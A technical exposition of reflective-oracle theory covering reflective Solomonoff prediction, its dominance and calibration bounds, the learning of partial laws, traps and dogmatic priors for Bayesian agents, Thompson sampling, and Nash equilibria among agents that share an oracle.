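An attempt succeeds here with probability 9/16, so the predictor needs about 1.8 attempts on average. In general, the average is 1 divided by the prior probability of the data. With these three programs and a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the average is about 5 × 10³⁰ attempts. The predictor still halts with probability 1, and anyone who wants its forecast can ask the oracle about the predictor instead of running it.

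### Weights that a program can only approach from below

Rejection sampling requires a machine that can draw programs with the right weights. This is easy if the weights are estimable, meaning that a program can calculate them to within any chosen margin of error. Weights based on the length of a program's code can meet this condition, but the usual weights in Solomonoff's theory do not.

Those weights are 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest description from which a fixed universal machine can reconstruct the hypothesis. A program that contains a list of the first million digits of π is long, but its K is small because a short program can generate the list. No program can calculate K in every case. A program can try all the short descriptions in parallel and record the shortest that has worked so far, but a shorter one may still be running. The estimate of K can only fall, so the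 estimate of 2^(−K) can only rise. A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is called lower-semicomputable.

If lower-semicomputable weights add up to exactly 1, they are also estimable, because once the estimates add up to 0.999, none of them can rise by more than 0.001. But the weights 2^(−K) add up to less than 1, and no program can calculate how much is missing.

A machine can still draw from such weights by a method that Wyeth and colleagues describe. The machine gives each program a share of the line from 0 to 1 and extends the share whenever the estimate of the program's weight rises. It picks a random point on the line by flipping coins and waits until some program's share covers the point. If the weights add up to 0.7, the machine waits forever 30% of the time, and it can never determine that it should stop.

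This breaks rejection sampling, because each new attempt can get stuck. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and gets stuck with probability 0.3. The predictor then outputs a bit only about once in 300 runs. The oracle would fill in the remaining probability, more than 99% of the forecast, and the problem would get worse with more data because successes would become rarer. Wyeth and colleagues accordingly note that the 2015 proof works for estimable weights but does not extend to lower-semicomputable ones.

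### A mixture that divides by its own probability

One could try to calculate the forecast directly. Let w(ν) be the weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(x) the probability it gives the string x. Bayes' rule says that the next bit is b with probability

Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(xb) / Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(x)

where xb is the string x followed by b. As with Solomonoff's forecasts, a program can approach both sums from below but not their ratio.

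Leike and colleagues got around this in 2016 by keeping the numerator and replacing the denominator with the probability that the completed predictor gives to x. The oracle can supply this number to any accuracy. The numerator still rises and the denominator no longer drifts, so a program can approach the fraction from below. A machine can therefore output bits with these probabilities.

Their argument takes only a few lines. Wyeth and colleagues wrote out the machine, which they call Q, and proved that it works (Theorem 20 of their paper). Kusum applies their construction to strings of bits, with the weights 2^(−K), and calls the completed predictor ξ^O. In that notation,

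P(Q outputs b after x) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(xb) / ξ^O(x)

The definition is not circular, even though ξ^O is the completion of Q, because ξ^O(x) depends only on forecasts for strings shorter than x, which earlier steps have already fixed. Q obtains its own code through Kleene's recursion theorem and passes it to the oracle instead of running it.

The proof that ξ^O dominates every hypothesis is by induction on the length of the string. The empty string has probability 1, which is at least the sum of the weights. Now suppose that ξ^O(x) is at least Σ w(ν) · ν(x) for some string x. This sum is positive because one of the hypotheses is a fair coin, which gives every string a positive probability. Q can therefore divide by ξ^O(x), and it outputs b with probability Σ w(ν) · ν(xb) / ξ^O(x). By the assumption, the probabilities of its two outputs add up to at most 1. Completion never lowers the probability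 of an output, so ξ^O(xb) is at least ξ^O(x) times the probability that Q outputs b. This product equals Σ w(ν) · ν(xb), so the inequality holds for xb, and by induction for every string. In particular, ξ^O(x) is at least 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν.

To show how the machine works, we reuse the three programs from the last example but lower the weight of "always 0" to 1/8, so that 1/8 of the total weight is missing. The last column shows one possible set of oracle values.

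| Bits so far | Q outputs 1 | Q outputs 0 | Q loops | Completed probability of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.85 |

In the second row, Q divides by 0.70, the completed probability of the first bit. The completed predictor gives the string 11 a probability of 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, which is more than the weighted sum, 0.5625. Its forecast is 0.85, while Bayes' rule gives 0.9 for the three programs alone.

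Subtracting the weighted sum from ξ^O for every string leaves a probability distribution scaled down to 1/8. So ξ^O is a Bayesian mixture with one extra hypothesis, determined by the oracle, that has the missing weight. Like any other hypothesis, it loses credence if it predicts badly.

Two programs can have the same completed distribution, and Kusum's sum counts each distribution only once. No machine can confirm that two distributions are equal, but a machine can confirm that they differ by finding a string to which they give different probabilities. Q can therefore add hypotheses to the sum as it finds that they are distinct.

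The extra work needed for the weights 2^(−K) makes little difference to the quality of the forecasts. The 2015 predictor gives positive weight to every program, including Q. So it dominates ξ^O, and through ξ^O every hypothesis ν, with a log loss that exceeds ν's by at most K(ν) bits plus a constant. The constant could be large, since it depends on the length of Q's code, but it is the same for every hypothesis and every string.

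### A predictor inside its own class

The reflective class contains the completed distribution of every oracle machine that uses O. ξ^O belongs to this class because it is the completion of Q, and it dominates every member, including itself.

No predictor among the ordinary programs that always produce their next bit can cover all the others. For any such predictor, another program can calculate each forecast to within 0.1 and print the bit that looks less likely. The predictor gives each of these bits a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ. The other program gives the same bits probability 1. The ratio of the two probabilities falls below any fixed fraction as n grows, so the predictor doesn't dominate that program.

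Solomonoff avoided this by also including programs that may stop printing, which makes the forecasts only limit-computable. Kusum notes that adding an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the same gap reappears at the higher level.

| Hypotheses | Dominant predictor | Can a machine of the same kind compute its forecasts to any accuracy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs without an oracle | Solomonoff induction | No, they are only limit-computable |
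| Programs with a deterministic oracle | Solomonoff induction with that oracle | No, they are only limit-computable with the oracle |
| Oracle machines with a reflective oracle, completed | ξ^O | Yes |

The reflective class also contains a contrary world, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor remark that people could build one around a real-world predictor. As with the liar machine, the solution is for the predictor to give each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, so that there is no longer a less likely bit for the contrary world to print.

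### World programs that may loop

Completion also removes a restriction on the 2015 agent, whose theorem requires W_A(a) to halt with probability 1. W can draw any oracle machine that takes an action as input and run a completed version of it, which halts with probability 1 and returns one of the finitely many outcomes in the utility table. The version of the oracle for larger alphabets provides the completed probabilities.

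In the earlier example, action 0 yielded 0.5 for certain, while action 1 looped with probability 0.2 and otherwise returned an outcome worth 0.65. The agent could choose either action. After completion, action 1 is worth at least 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, whatever outcomes the oracle assigns to the looping runs, so the agent must choose it.

But the invented outcomes can also determine which action the agent chooses. If action 1 returned an outcome worth only 0.6 when it didn't loop, its completed value could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68, depending on the outcomes the oracle supplied. A predictor can correct for a bad invented outcome after seeing the next bit, but the 2015 agent can't, because it makes only one choice. The prior can cover every program, but for programs that loop, it covers a completed version whose consequences may be unrelated to the code.

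### What one can compute from the forecasts

Because ξ^O belongs to its own class, new hypotheses can use its forecasts. One example is a world in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow the forecasts of ξ^O. Suppose a program can request forecasts of ξ^O to any accuracy and use them to calculate a hypothesis's next-bit probabilities to any accuracy. Kusum proves that the hypothesis is then the completion of some oracle machine, and so is in the class.

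In the proof, that machine runs the program and uses the oracle to answer its requests. Binary search can return a slightly different approximation each time, so the machine stores every approximation it returns and reuses it if the program repeats the request. The program then behaves as if it were reading from one fixed table. The machine turns the resulting probabilities into random bits and halts with probability 1, so completion doesn't change its distribution.

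A hypothesis built in this way takes few bits to describe, because the program only has to describe how to revise the forecasts and doesn't have to include the forecasts themselves. If the program has k bits, ξ^O gives every string at least 2^(−k−c) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, where c is a constant.

Kusum then considers the converse and shows that even if a predictor dominates every hypothesis in the class, its forecasts may not be enough to compute them all. For any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a distribution that always stays within a factor of two of the predictor but that no program can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

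We can hide an uncomputable sequence of bits in a new distribution by altering some of the predictor's forecasts. Consider the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, which end at their first 0. After the nth of these, the new distribution doubles the predictor's odds of a 1 if the nth hidden bit is 1, and halves them if it is 0. For example, if the predictor's forecast after 110 is 1/2, the new forecast is 2/3 or 1/3. Any sequence has at most one first 0, so at most one forecast along it changes, and the probabilities that the two distributions give it never differ by more than a factor of two. But anyone who could compute the new distribution from the old one could recover the hidden bits by comparing the two.

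The same device can store useful information. Kusum defines a second predictor, ξ̂^O, which agrees with ξ^O except after these strings. Each string now stands for one oracle machine and one string of earlier bits. If the machine's completed probability of a 1 after those bits is p, the new forecast is 1/3 + p/3. For example, a probability of 0.3 is stored as a forecast of about 0.433, and can be recovered by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. The altered forecasts all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and a sequence has at most one of the special strings as a prefix, so ξ̂^O gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ^O gives it. It therefore also dominates the whole class.

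The hypotheses computable from the forecasts of ξ̂^O are exactly the members of the reflective class. Describing a hypothesis in terms of these forecasts takes as many bits as describing an oracle machine for it, up to a constant. However, recovering a hypothesis may require the predictor's forecasts after strings that never occur.

This establishes that such a predictor exists, but it does so by writing a lookup table into forecasts that hardly affect performance. Whether ξ^O has the same property without the table is still an open question. Kusum's hidden-bit example doesn't settle it, because its distribution may lie outside the reflective class. It is also unknown whether the class contains a dominant predictor that lacks the property.

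## How does the agent learn which world it is in?

To learn which world it is in, the 2015 agent must update its credences on its evidence. A simple form of rejection sampling does this. If we run the combined world program W many times and discard every run that conflicts with the evidence, each world's share of the remaining runs is the agent's updated credence in that world.

Suppose the evidence is a string of bits. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 under law A, and with probability 0.5 under law B. The agent starts with credence 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and then sees ten 1s in a row. In 100,000 runs of W we would expect the following:

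| | Law A | Law B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that draw this law | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs that also produce ten 1s | 6,974 | 78 | 7,052 |
| Share of the surviving runs | 98.9% | 1.1% | 100% |

About 7% of the runs survive. The agent's credence in A rises to 0.989, and the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 rises from 0.58 to 0.896. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each 1 is 1.8 times as likely under A as under B, so ten of them multiply the odds on A by about 357, from 1 to 4 to about 89 to 1. A 0 would then divide those odds by 5.

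The agent can choose using the runs that match its evidence, just as it chose using the prior. Let W_A(a) simulate the world up to the moment of choice, start again with a fresh draw if the simulated evidence differs from the real evidence, and insert the action a once they agree. If the evidence had positive probability and the simulations halt, this program also halts, and the theorem about the agent's choice still applies. Suppose a bet is worth 1 if the next bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and declining is worth 0.7. The agent would decline before seeing the ten 1s and accept afterwards. The rarity of matching runs doesn't matter, because the agent passes the program to the oracle instead of running it.

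### How far a predictor can fall behind

An agent that considers only two laws may leave out the true one. The reflective predictor ξ^O covers every oracle machine and dominates them all, which limits how badly it can predict.

Log loss is the usual name for the surprise defined earlier, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 always costs one bit, and a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.3 if it is wrong. The losses on successive bits add up to the loss on the whole string. For a hypothesis ν whose shortest description has K(ν) bits, dominance therefore means that

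total loss of ξ^O on x − total loss of ν on x ≤ K(ν)

The bound holds whatever produced the string. In the example with two laws, the prior of 1/5 takes the place of 2^(−K), so the mixture's total loss can never exceed law A's by more than log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. After ten 1s, the mixture has lost 3.83 bits and law A 1.52, so the gap is already 2.31 bits and can hardly grow.

If ν is the true process, the bound also implies that the forecasts converge. When the true chance of a 1 is p and the forecast is q, the forecast's average extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least 2(p − q)² nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. The expected sum of ξ^O's squared errors over an endless future is therefore at most about 0.35 · K(ν), or 35 for a 100-bit hypothesis. Because this sum is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. Fallenstein,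 Soares and Taylor state this convergence for their own reflective predictor, in every environment that an oracle machine can compute.

Evidence can still mislead the agent for a while, but if law A is true, the chance that the agent's credence in A ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. The credence falls that far only if the mixture assigns the data at least a hundred times the probability that A does. The mixture's probabilities for all such outcomes add up to at most 1, so A's add up to at most 1/100.

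An agent can forecast well without having identified the true program. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a Bayesian's credence concentrates on environments indistinguishable from the true one, and generally not on the true one itself. In the earlier example of a probe that never reports back, the ratio between the agent's credences in the forest and in the breakdown never changes.

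### A world built to defeat the predictor

The contrary world outputs whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability. It queries the oracle on whether the predictor's probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This world looks like a counterexample to convergence, although it is one of the predictor's hypotheses.

In this example, a predictor has credence 0.1 in the contrary world and 0.9 in law A, and the contrary world is the real one. The table shows one possible run, in which the first three bits are 0.

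| Bit | Credence in the contrary world | Its chance of outputting 1 | Forecast of a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

At the first bit, law A dominates the forecast, so the contrary world outputs 0 for certain and the predictor is badly wrong. This raises its credence in the contrary world above 1/2. From then on, as with the liar machine, the only consistent forecast is 1/2, so the oracle must randomize its answers with whatever probability brings the mixture to 1/2. As law A loses credence, that probability approaches 1/2, and the contrary world behaves more and more like a fair coin.

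The log-loss bound shows that ξ^O must end up in the same position. Whenever its forecast is not exactly 1/2, the contrary world outputs the less likely bit, so ξ^O incurs more than one bit of loss and the hypothesis "this is the contrary world" incurs none. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, ξ^O incurs one bit of loss and the hypothesis incurs at most one bit on average. If the hypothesis has a description of K bits, the expected number of forecasts other than 1/2 is therefore less than K. With probability 1, the forecast is exactly 1/2 from some point onwards.

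### Laws that fix only part of what happens

Many laws predict only a small part of what happens in the world. The law of gravity predicts where a thrown ball will land, but not who will throw it or when. The convergence argument above needs a hypothesis that gives the right probability to every bit, and there may be no such hypothesis if no program generates the part that the law doesn't predict.

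Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied sequences in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, as in 00110011110011. They remark that any child would quickly learn the pattern. The same structure appears when a program learns to label images of letters. A simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no simple rule generates the images.

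They proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. For some sequences that obey it forever, the probability M gives to the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. The cause is the probability that M loses to programs that stop printing, which is in effect a forecast that the sequence has ended. The proof constructs strings after which this lost probability is close to one:

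1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string.
2. Approximate M from below until the probability of the current string followed by some bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. Then add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Repeat the second step for as long as possible.

Each new bit rules out more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ additions, when M gives each continuation at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the procedure is itself a short program that needs only the number n. It prints the string, then searches forever for another bit to add. For n = 100, specifying n takes about 13 bits. Apart from constant factors, M therefore gives the string at least 2⁻¹³ and its two continuations together at most 2⁻⁹⁹, so under M the sequence has almost certainly ended.

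If we join many such strings, with n growing fast enough, and then write every bit twice, the resulting sequence obeys the copying rule. Infinitely often, M assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the sequence ending in the middle of a pair. M's probability for the correct even bit still always stays above some positive constant, so the failure is limited.

Lattimore and colleagues also solved this problem by rescaling M's forecasts so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. The rescaled predictor learns every computable rule that fixes certain bits and leaves the others open. This surprised them, because other results about Solomonoff induction hardly depend on rescaling. Their proof does not show how fast the predictor learns, and they left open whether the result extends to rules that fix only the probability of a bit.

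### How the reflective predictor learns partial laws

Kusum answers both questions for ξ^O by building a hypothesis to compare it with. For the copying rule, the comparison hypothesis is the member of the reflective class mentioned earlier, in which the even bits copy the bits before them and the odd bits follow ξ^O's own forecasts. (The corresponding hypothesis for ordinary Solomonoff induction can fall outside its class.)

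If the comparison hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the total loss of ξ^O can exceed that of the hypothesis by at most 100 bits. The two make identical forecasts at odd positions, so their losses there cancel, and the comparison hypothesis loses nothing at even positions. The total loss of ξ^O over all the even positions is therefore at most 100 bits. It can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and the probability it gives the correct even bit must converge to 1. This holds even if the odd bits are uncomputable or an adversary chooses them after studying the predictor.

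Kusum's Theorem 2.6 extends the argument to any rule that sets a computable lower limit l and upper limit u on the probability that the next bit is 1. Both limits may depend on the bits so far. For example, the rule "after a 0, the chance of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4" has l = 0.2 and u = 0.4 after a 0, and l = 0 and u = 1 after a 1, because it doesn't restrict the next bit there. A rule that fixes the next bit or its exact probability has l = u.

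Let d be the distance from ξ^O's forecast to the permitted range, which is zero if the forecast lies inside it. The theorem states that for every process that obeys the rule, computable or not, d converges to zero with probability 1. The expected number of times that d exceeds ε is at most

B / (2ε²), where B ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2

Here K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The proof has four steps:

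1. Build a comparison hypothesis that moves each forecast of ξ^O to the nearest point in the permitted range. Describing it takes at most K(l, u) + C bits, including the constant from the dominance bound, so its total advantage over ξ^O is at most B in natural-logarithm units.
2. Show that every move helps on average. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 0.4 and ξ^O forecasts 0.7, so the comparison hypothesis forecasts 0.4. If the true chance is 0.4, it gains 0.19 on average, and if the true chance is 0.3, further from the bad forecast, it gains 0.32. The average gain is never less than the divergence between the two forecasts.
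3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which makes this divergence at least 2d². In the example d is 0.3, and 2d² is 0.18.
4. Add up the gains. Their expected total is at most B, and every error larger than ε contributes more than 2ε², so the expected number of such errors is at most B/(2ε²).

If K(l, u) + C is 100 bits, B is about 69. On average, ξ^O then makes at most about 3,500 errors larger than 0.1 over the whole future, and at most about 350,000 larger than 0.01. The theorem doesn't determine when these errors occur, and C could be large.

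An appendix extends the result to rules about several bits at once, such as "the chance that the next three bits include a 1 is at least 0.9". For rules about the next m bits, the bound grows roughly in proportion to m. Kosoy had earlier built a forecaster that learns much more general partial laws. Kusum's theorem covers simpler laws but applies to the Solomonoff predictor itself and bounds its total error. The theorem does not settle whether ordinary Solomonoff induction, with rescaled forecasts, can learn rules that specify only probabilities.

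### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 actually happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Bayesians always expect to be calibrated because, according to their own beliefs, their forecasts are right on average. Kusum proves the stronger result that ξ^O is calibrated on every sequence, whatever produced it.

Suppose ξ^O kept forecasting 0.7 in situations where the next bit turned out to be 1 in 80% of cases. A comparison hypothesis that raised those forecasts to 0.75 and left the rest alone would gain an average of 0.027 bits on ξ^O each time. If the hypothesis took 100 bits to describe, it could gain at most 100 bits in total, so the discrepancy could last for only about 3,700 such forecasts.

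The exact statement uses a range of forecasts, such as 0.65 to 0.75, and gives less weight to forecasts near its edges. This makes the weights continuous, so a program can calculate them from approximate forecasts. If the total weight of the forecasts in the range grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average forecast approaches zero.

Calibration alone is a weak property, since a predictor that always forecast 1/2 on the sequence 010101… would be calibrated but learn nothing. The log-loss bound rules out such forecasts for ξ^O, because a short program predicts the sequence perfectly.

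### Traps and bad priors

Once the agent acts, its evidence depends on its choices. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extend a theorem of Hutter's to the reflective class. The theorem is that as a Bayesian agent follows any fixed policy, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the truth. This doesn't cover policies the agent doesn't follow.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.5 at each step. The right door either gives 1 at every step or leads to a trap with a reward of 0 forever. The agent assigns these possibilities credences of 0.4 and 0.6, so going right has an expected reward of 0.4 per step, and the agent goes left. It learns nothing about the right door, so its credences don't change and it goes left at every later step. If the right door was the good one, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

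The agent stops learning because of the trap. If it could return to the left door after a bad result, it would try the right door as long as a reward at the next step was worth more than a third of the same reward now. But when one wrong step can cause a permanent loss, avoiding the right door is the best choice given the agent's prior, so the agent may never find out that its prior was wrong.

A bad prior can have the same effect in almost any environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with AIXI's usual mixture of environments and choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives this environment a very high weight.

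For example, a dogmatic prior might give the threatening environment about 99% of the weight and the original mixture about 1%. As long as the agent obeys the policy, both predict the same observations, so no observation can shift credence from one to the other. If the agent deviates, it gets a reward of 0 with probability 0.99 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.01. The agent therefore keeps obeying the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

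This prior gives every computable environment some weight, so its predictions still converge along the path the agent follows. In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar result can hold for AIXI. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. AIXI's Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved earlier, therefore doesn't distinguish it from an agent that does nothing.

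A dogmatic prior is an artificial construction. Requiring a natural universal machine might exclude it, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. In the example of the doors, a moderately pessimistic prior is enough to stop the agent from exploring, so the lack of exploration seems to be a general feature of Bayes-optimal agents rather than a product of odd priors.

### Thompson sampling

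One remedy is to make the agent act on hypotheses that it considers unlikely. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues apply it to general environments. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using its current credences as the probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for a period long enough to include nearly all of the discounted future reward.
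3. Update on everything it has observed and draw again.

At the two doors, such an agent chooses the right-hand door in the first period with probability 0.4. If it goes left, its credences don't change and it draws again, so it has a 99.4% chance of trying the right-hand door within ten periods. If that door is the good one, the agent learns this and stays.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. At each time, compare the reward it can expect from then on with the reward that the best policy could obtain from the same position. The expected difference converges to zero in every environment in the agent's class. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains why by considering what the agent might draw:

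- **An environment whose best policy is also nearly best in the real one.** The agent does well by following it.
- **An environment that promises more reward than the real one offers.** The agent follows its policy, gets less than the environment predicted and lowers its credence in it.
- **An environment that promises less than the real one offers.** Following its policy may never expose the error. But the agent's credence in the true environment doesn't fall to zero, so it keeps drawing good policies as well. These bring more reward than the pessimistic environment predicted, and the agent lowers its credence in it.

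The agent can overcome a dogmatic prior in the same way, because it sometimes draws an environment in which disobedience is the better choice. It then disobeys, nothing terrible happens, and its credence in the threat falls sharply. This can take a very long time. If its credence in environments that favour disobedience is one in a million, it should expect to obey for about a million periods first. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its authors think that a general rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

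Convergence in mean allows the agent to keep making mistakes, provided they become rarer. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a detour gives none but might start giving more than 1/2 at some unknown future time. The agent checks the detour infinitely many times, because the reward could still appear after any number of failed checks. If it never appears, every check is a mistake of the same size, so the difference from the best policy doesn't converge to zero on any single run, although the probability of a mistake at a given time does.

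Asymptotic optimality also does not count what the agent has already lost. If the right door leads to the trap, the agent will eventually enter it, and from then on every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. "Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" advises caution about the property for this reason, since it requires the agent to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure. The paper proves a stronger guarantee for environments in which an agent can always recover most of the value it has lost. With suitable discounting, the agent's average loss of reward per step, compared with following the best policy from the beginning, then converges to zero.

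Even without traps, Thompson sampling can be wasteful. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.999, and one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent uses the reliable lever and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. At the two doors, a Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.5 per step, while a Thompson sampler's expected long-run average under the same credences is 0.4.

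A designer can compromise between Bayes-optimal action and exploration, because the reflective class contains its own Bayesian mixture. The mixture can therefore be one of the environments the agent draws, and the agent's credence in it never changes. If that credence is 0.99, the agent acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would in 99% of periods and explores in some of the others. At the two doors, it would eventually try the right door, after going left for about 250 periods on average.

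## What happens when the world contains other agents of the same kind?

When several agents choose by querying the same reflective oracle, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could do better on average by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be random, but a player in equilibrium randomises only among actions that are tied for best. In ordinary Matching Pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play heads with probability one half.

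Fallenstein and colleagues prove this without changing the agent. Other agents are just more code in the world program, so the proof only requires applying the single-agent theorem to each one.

### Several agents in one world program

Suppose the world contains n agents with programs A_1 to A_n. We can write the combined world program as

W() = F(A_1(), …, A_n())

where F is everything in the world except the agents' choices, including the random draw of a hypothesis. To find out what its own action would cause, agent i uses a program W_i(a), which is F with action a in the i-th place and the other agents' programs left as they are. The rest of the construction is the same as before:

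E_i() = flip((u_i(W_i(1)) − u_i(W_i(0)) + 1)/2)

A_i() = O(E_i, 1/2)

E_i runs W_i, which runs the other agents' programs. Each of those makes one query and halts, so no simulation goes on forever.

In the agents' game, player i's payoff from the actions a_1 to a_n is the average of u_i(F(a_1, …, a_n)). Let s_i be the probability that agent i outputs 1. Theorem 4.1 of the 2015 paper states that s_1 to s_n form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O meets the two conditions of a reflective oracle on the queries (E_1, 1/2) to (E_n, 1/2).

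The proof starts with one agent i and holds the other agents' probabilities fixed. Agent i's strategy is a best reply if it gives positive probability only to actions that maximise the average of u_i(W_i(a)). By Theorem 3.1, it does so exactly when O meets the two conditions on (E_i, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium every agent's strategy is a best reply, so O must meet the conditions on all n queries.

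The proof relies on the independence of the oracle's answers, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

Any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs fits this form. F can return the list of actions, and the utility tables contain the payoffs. Since a reflective oracle exists, every such game has an equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. To construct this oracle, we fix its answers to the n decision queries at the equilibrium probabilities and use the 2015 existence theorem to fill in the rest of the table. Theorem 4.1 then guarantees that the fixed answers also meet the conditions.

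### Matching Pennies when the physics is uncertain

Uncertainty about the laws of physics requires no extra machinery, because F makes the draw. Suppose player 1 is the matcher and player 2 the mismatcher, and both have credence 0.8 that the game works normally. With credence 0.2, the laws of physics make player 1 win whenever it plays heads and lose whenever it plays tails, whatever player 2 does. The winner gets utility 1 and the loser 0. Averaging over the two laws gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

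| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays heads | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Player 1 plays tails | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 plays heads and q the probability that player 2 does. For player 1, heads is worth 0.2 + 0.8q and tails is worth 0.8 − 0.8q, which are equal when q = 0.375. For player 2, heads is worth 1 − p and tails is worth 0.2 + 0.6p, which are equal when p = 0.5.

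If output 1 stands for heads, the two decision machines have these probabilities of outputting 1:

P(E_1 = 1) = 0.2 + 0.8q

P(E_2 = 1) = 0.9 − 0.8p

If q were above 0.375, P(E_1 = 1) would be above 1/2, so the oracle would have to make player 1 play heads for certain. P(E_2 = 1) would then fall to 0.1, so the oracle would have to make player 2 play tails for certain, and q would be 0. If q were below 0.375, player 1 would play tails for certain and player 2 would play heads for certain, so q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is 0.375. Player 2 must then be indifferent, which requires p = 0.5.

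Every reflective oracle therefore answers 1 to player 1's query half the time and to player 2's query 37.5% of the time. Neither player's program contains the number 0.375 or flips a coin to choose its action. The contradiction for deterministic players disappears because each player can know the other's exact odds but can't exploit them. The strange law favours heads for player 1, but player 2 cancels the advantage by playing tails more often, so each player wins half the time.

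Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with self-ratification, a condition that Joyce and Gibbard discuss as an extension of causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice after the agent accounts for the evidence that it is choosing that action. In ordinary Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, a matcher that decides on heads learns that its opponent will play tails, and then prefers tails. If it decides to flip a fair coin instead, it has no such reason to change its mind.

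The players don't need to agree about physics either. The proof handles one player at a time, so each can use its own credences to calculate its payoffs. Player 2's odds have to make player 1 indifferent, so they depend on player 1's credence in the strange law:

| Player 1's credence in the strange law | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 37.5% |
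| 0.4 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.6 | always | never |

Player 2's own credence in the strange law makes no difference unless player 2 is certain of the law, in which case player 2 can't affect the result. Player 2 may think the law is nonsense and still play tails more often because player 1 takes it seriously. Player 2 can do this because its world program contains player 1's program, including player 1's prior.

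### One oracle, one equilibrium

Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two agents want to meet. Each gets utility 1 if they meet at the park, 0.5 if they meet at the station and 0 if they miss each other. There are three equilibria, and each has reflective oracles that produce it:

| Oracle's answers to both agents | What happens | Expected utility for each |
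| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "park" | They meet at the park | 1 |
| Always "station" | They meet at the station | 0.5 |
| "Park" with probability 1/3 | They miss each other with probability 4/9 | 0.33 |

The oracle's answers, rather than the agents, determine which of these equilibria is played. Each agent asks only which action is better given what the other will do. In the second row, each agent knows that they would both be better off at the park, but also that the other is going to the station, so the station is its best choice. The same oracle can send one pair of agents playing this game to the park and another pair to the station, even if their programs differ only in some dummy instructions.

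Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other. It is a strong assumption that agents share this fixed point. If one agent's oracle selected the park and the other's selected the station, each would be wrongly certain of meeting the other.

The shared oracle is a reasonable idealisation. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must know the odds of every outcome of each action in every possible world, and in this game those odds depend on the other agent's choice. The payoffs leave three possibilities open, so something else must determine which is true. The oracle does this without ruling out any equilibrium that classical game theory allows. Classical theory also usually assumes that players know which equilibrium they are in.

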